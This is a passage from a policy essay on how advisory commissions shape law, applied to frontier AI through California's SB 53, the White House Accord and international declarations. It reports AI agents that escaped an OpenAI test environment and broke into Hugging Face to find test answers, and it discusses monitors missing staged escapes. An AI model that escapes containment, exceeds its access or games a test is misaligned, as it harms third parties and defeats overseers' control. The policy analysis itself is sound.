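Meanwhile, a dispute arose in care for older people that was much like the one the commission had wanted to prevent. From November 2025 a compulsory tool used assessors' data to set each person's level of funding, and the assessors could not override it. Some people asked for a new assessment because their health had declined, and the tool put them in a lower category. By July the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors use their judgement again,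 and Chaney says the government then accepted a narrower change that covers results that are "clearly incorrect".

In November the government also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent gained access to a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator might do some of the monitoring the commission wanted, but the stated reason for it is the Medicare incident.

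The Australian case suggests that a crisis, good information and a willing government are not always enough for advice to be carried out. The commission's wording partly explains the result. It asked the government to "consider" legislation, so ministers could accept the recommendation without legislating. The framework would also restrict the government's own agencies, as the disclosure duties in New York would have done. Executives may be slower to restrict themselves than to regulate drivers or drone owners. The Privacy Act bound federal agencies within 17 months, but Congress passed it when trust in the executive was very low. The Pentagon also bound itself quickly, but to principles general enough to leave it a lot of freedom. This explanation came from the Australian case, so it needs testing on others.

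### Too few cases for seven explanations

The table has too few cases to separate the seven explanations. If each is either present or absent in a case, there are 128 possible combinations, but the table has only nine rows, two of which concern the same German report. In New York, the city withheld information, its officials chaired the task force, and the members could publish only what everyone accepted. Any one of these might have been enough to produce weak advice, and the table cannot show which of them mattered.

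Choosing only well-documented cases adds to the problem. Assessments also change with time. New York would have looked like a quick success in 2020, when it had a new algorithms officer, and the Danish reporting duty seemed secure in 2022. The comparison can show that an explanation is incomplete, as the Australian case does for several explanations, but it cannot show how much each cause mattered.

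### Influence through words

A table of rules may miss most of the influence that commissions have through ideas. The American sociologist Carol Weiss argued in the 1970s that social research rarely settles a particular decision. More often, it gradually changes how officials understand a problem, which she called its "enlightenment function". On this view, commissions matter mainly because they give people terms and distinctions to use in arguments.

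Advice sometimes had influence beyond its formal adoption by government. The *Belmont Report*'s three principles shaped how researchers discuss consent and risk well beyond the department that accepted them. Car companies took up the idea of a positive risk balance two years before Germany passed its automated driving act, although some of them may have brought the idea to the country's ethics commission. The 1973 principles on personal records had little immediate effect on private companies, but later privacy laws drew on them.

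But this kind of influence is hard to disprove, because almost any later debate will share some words with an earlier report. Governments can also use the same words in place of action. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012 without defining them. Australia's planned framework is meant to recognise the importance of "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", but most of the agencies in the commissioner's check did not disclose whether they automate decisions. Denmark may soon provide a better test of Weiss's argument, because if the reporting duty ends as planned, large companies that still publish a data ethics policy in 2028 will be doing so by choice.

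## How the pattern applies to advice on frontier AI

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He asked a group of academics for advice instead. They published their final report on 17 June 2025, and Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, 104 days later, on 29 September. Every statute in the earlier comparison took at least 17 months. Conditions were favourable in California because the governor wanted a law he could sign, legislators already had a bill to put the advice into, and the final version cost industry fairly little.

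### California's working group and SB 53

The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who was then running the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The group studied how governments had dealt with other industries, including tobacco, whose producers had hidden evidence of harm. It then proposed principles for "evidence-based" legislation, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog. It took no position on any particular bill.

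They called their approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, calls the law a critical first step. Cuéllar and Scott Singer, one of the California report's two lead writers, helped write the guide, so it is not an outside assessment. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates.

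The opening findings of SB 53, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credit the working group and repeat several principles from its report almost word for word. One finding reads, "Whistleblower protections and public-facing information sharing are key instruments to increase transparency." The working group's version also listed third-party evaluations, but legislators removed that item, which would have cost companies the most.

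Not all of SB 53 can have come from the report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, put whistleblower protections into SB 53 in February 2025, before the working group published its first draft in March. He added the main duties on transparency and incident reporting in July, after the final report, but these could also have come from SB 1047 or from the safety frameworks some AI companies were already publishing voluntarily. Three campaign groups also sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The working group probably did more to make a second bill acceptable to the governor than to devise its contents.

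| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and testing | More public disclosure | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Carried over |
| Training data and effects after release | More public disclosure | No comparable duty | Omitted |
| Incidents | A system for reporting adverse events | Reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Carried over, narrowly defined |
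| Whistleblowers | Clear protections | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks | Partly carried over |
| Outside evaluation | Third-party assessment, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Mostly omitted |

A requirement for outside evaluation nearly became law. A California State Assembly analysis describes amendments that would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, starting only in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. According to the analysis, these amendments "implement the Working Group's recommendations". The final law does not require these audits, so even official acknowledgement of advice halfway through the process does not show that the advice became law.

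Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for requiring companies to disclose their intentions without verifying that they comply. It also notes that SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments and created a regulatory board. The working group had not asked for either, so their absence from SB 53 shows what the governor would not accept, not that the group's advice was rejected.

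LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general law protects employees who report violations of the law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53's whistleblower section extends protection to certain employees who report such a danger if it is catastrophic. It does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous abilities. A contractor who finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen therefore has less protection than a covered employee who finds the same thing.

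### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says there were about 700 agents and the attack lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

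OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53 because, state officials said, it fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A loss of control generally has to cause injury or damage before the duty applies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Wiener says Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed a narrower law. A reporting duty that begins only after harm occurs gives officials little chance to learn from near misses, which is a major purpose of accident reporting in aviation.

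The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in a different way, by releasing new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If this is true, it would be a clearer violation than failing to report the attack, because the law requires companies to follow their own published frameworks.

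California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta wants court orders that would make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe. The state had apparently not fined anybody under the law by early December.

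The fines under the older law could be small because they are limited to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, the fines would total at most $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation.

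OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had published detailed reports, was cooperating with Bonta's office and faced a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the dispute yet. But Bonta can ask a judge to order disclosure, which New York's task force could not do when the city refused to name its systems.

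### The White House Accord

The second example is a set of promises, with no advisory report behind it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

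- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce its plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about board committees is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to convene them by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor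 model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no legal duty, though according to its text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Legally, it is more like the 2016 drone privacy practices than the Pentagon's AI principles, which officials had to follow as orders. But it is more specific than the drone practices, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor.

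It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Suppose an auditor stages 20 escapes from a company's test environment in April and the monitoring software misses three. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which should see that the company fixes the fault. But the company may continue training its models in the meantime, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the government or the public.

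Two people from the auditing business want rules for auditors themselves. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. Both would gain from rules that favour established firms. Still, New York's law on hiring software supports their concern, because it made audits compulsory without requiring employers to achieve a particular result.

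Congress could make the promises enforceable by specifying in a statute who may audit, what the auditor may see, who receives the findings and what happens after a bad one. Agencies that buy AI could write the same terms into their contracts. A company could also write the four layers into its published framework under SB 53, and California could then fine it for not following them. Even without these measures, a company that falsely advertises its compliance risks a lawsuit for deception, which is part of what Bonta alleges about OpenAI's earlier safety promises. That risk also gives companies a reason to promise less in public.

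### International reports and declarations

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the more than 100 experts who contribute to it. They summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. They avoid recommending particular policies, so governments have no recommendations to accept or reject. The report's influence has to come through other people's advice. The California working group, for example, drew on the first edition, from January 2025.

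Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. They answer to no one if they decide that testing is not appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

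Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Member states have no duty to reply. Guterres' term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor, who may have other priorities, will be in office for most of that year.

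The treaty behind international vehicle rules sets governments a deadline for objecting and counts silence as consent. AI has no comparable treaty, and governments now show little willingness to negotiate one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift in international AI meetings from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, and an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, mainly in American states. Ziosi says SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, but this can be only partly true of New York, whose legislature passed its own bill days before the California report came out.

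### Where the comparison weakens

Frontier AI has no agreed measure of danger as simple as a drone's weight. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. These thresholds are as easy to write into law as 250 grams is for drones, but computing power measures the effort that went into a model, not the harm it can do. If a better training method achieves the same abilities with a tenth of the computing, a model that would have needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations needs only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law no longer covers it. California's technology department must recommend updates every year, but only legislators can adopt them.

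The timing also differs. Authorities approve a car before its manufacturer sells it, and until then it is mostly on test tracks or under supervision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so an approval at release would have come too late. According to the complaint, OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. AI also changes faster than the procedures in the earlier cases moved. The 1974 American law on research ethics gave the health secretary 240 days to publish a recommendation and decide on it, and a leading AI company can release several models in that time.

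Six frontier AI developers are much easier to inspect than thousands of employers with hiring software. But these companies employ many of the people who understand the models best, and they hold most of the evidence. A regulator also cannot learn much from averages across so few companies, and an anonymous incident report may be easy to trace to its source.

The most important difference may be the harm involved. Regulators of cars and drones could learn from accidents, but they might not get another chance to prevent the worst harms from frontier AI. A falling drone injures the people beneath it, and the authorities can change the rule before the next one falls. An AI agent can attack computers in several countries within hours. Bonta's complaint mentions a foreign government's health databases among the later targets. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, changing the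 rule afterwards would not reverse the damage.

Supporters of stronger oversight can reply that these differences make access to information and duties to respond more valuable. Officials need test results if there is no simple measure of danger, and they need internal reports if the danger arises inside the company. If any fixed rule will soon be out of date, the law can set a deadline for reconsidering it. In the example of the missed escapes, the company could have 15 days to tell a regulator how it will fix the monitoring, and the regulator could have 30 more days to accept the plan or give reasons for refusing. Legislators could set both deadlines without knowing how well monitoring software should work. Security details could stay confidential, as incident reports under SB 53 already do.

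The argument is convincing for faults that people can still correct. But knowing about a danger of irreversible harm helps only if someone can also stop a training run or a release. Neither SB 53 nor the accord gives any official that power.

### The case against early binding rules

Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in policies that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The computing threshold is a good example of a rule that could age badly. The EU's AI Act suggests another danger, since legislators set dates for duties before the standards were ready and then had to postpone those dates.

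Cost is a separate objection. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during development, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" protecting large companies from smaller competitors. The $500 million revenue threshold removes much of this concern for now, but the objection would become stronger if legislators extended the duties to smaller developers.

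*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, warns that reporting could become mere paperwork. Large developers must send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even if nothing has changed. Unless officials analyse the summaries, the few findings that matter could be lost among the rest. This is a better argument for hiring analysts than for ending the reports, but reporting will still become paperwork if a state doesn't pay for the staff.

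The drone threshold is a useful counterexample to the general case for waiting for better evidence. The FAA adopted the 250-gram threshold despite gaps in its evidence, and it has lasted almost 11 years. But the rule was easy to comply with, and a mistake would have been easy to correct. Disclosure and incident reporting for frontier AI come close to meeting both conditions. Fixed limits on model capabilities and licences for every training run meet them less clearly, so their supporters need stronger evidence that the danger is near.

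From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents that companies have reported. If the summary leaves out attacks like the one on Hugging Face because they injured nobody, legislators will have a specific reason to lower the reporting threshold.
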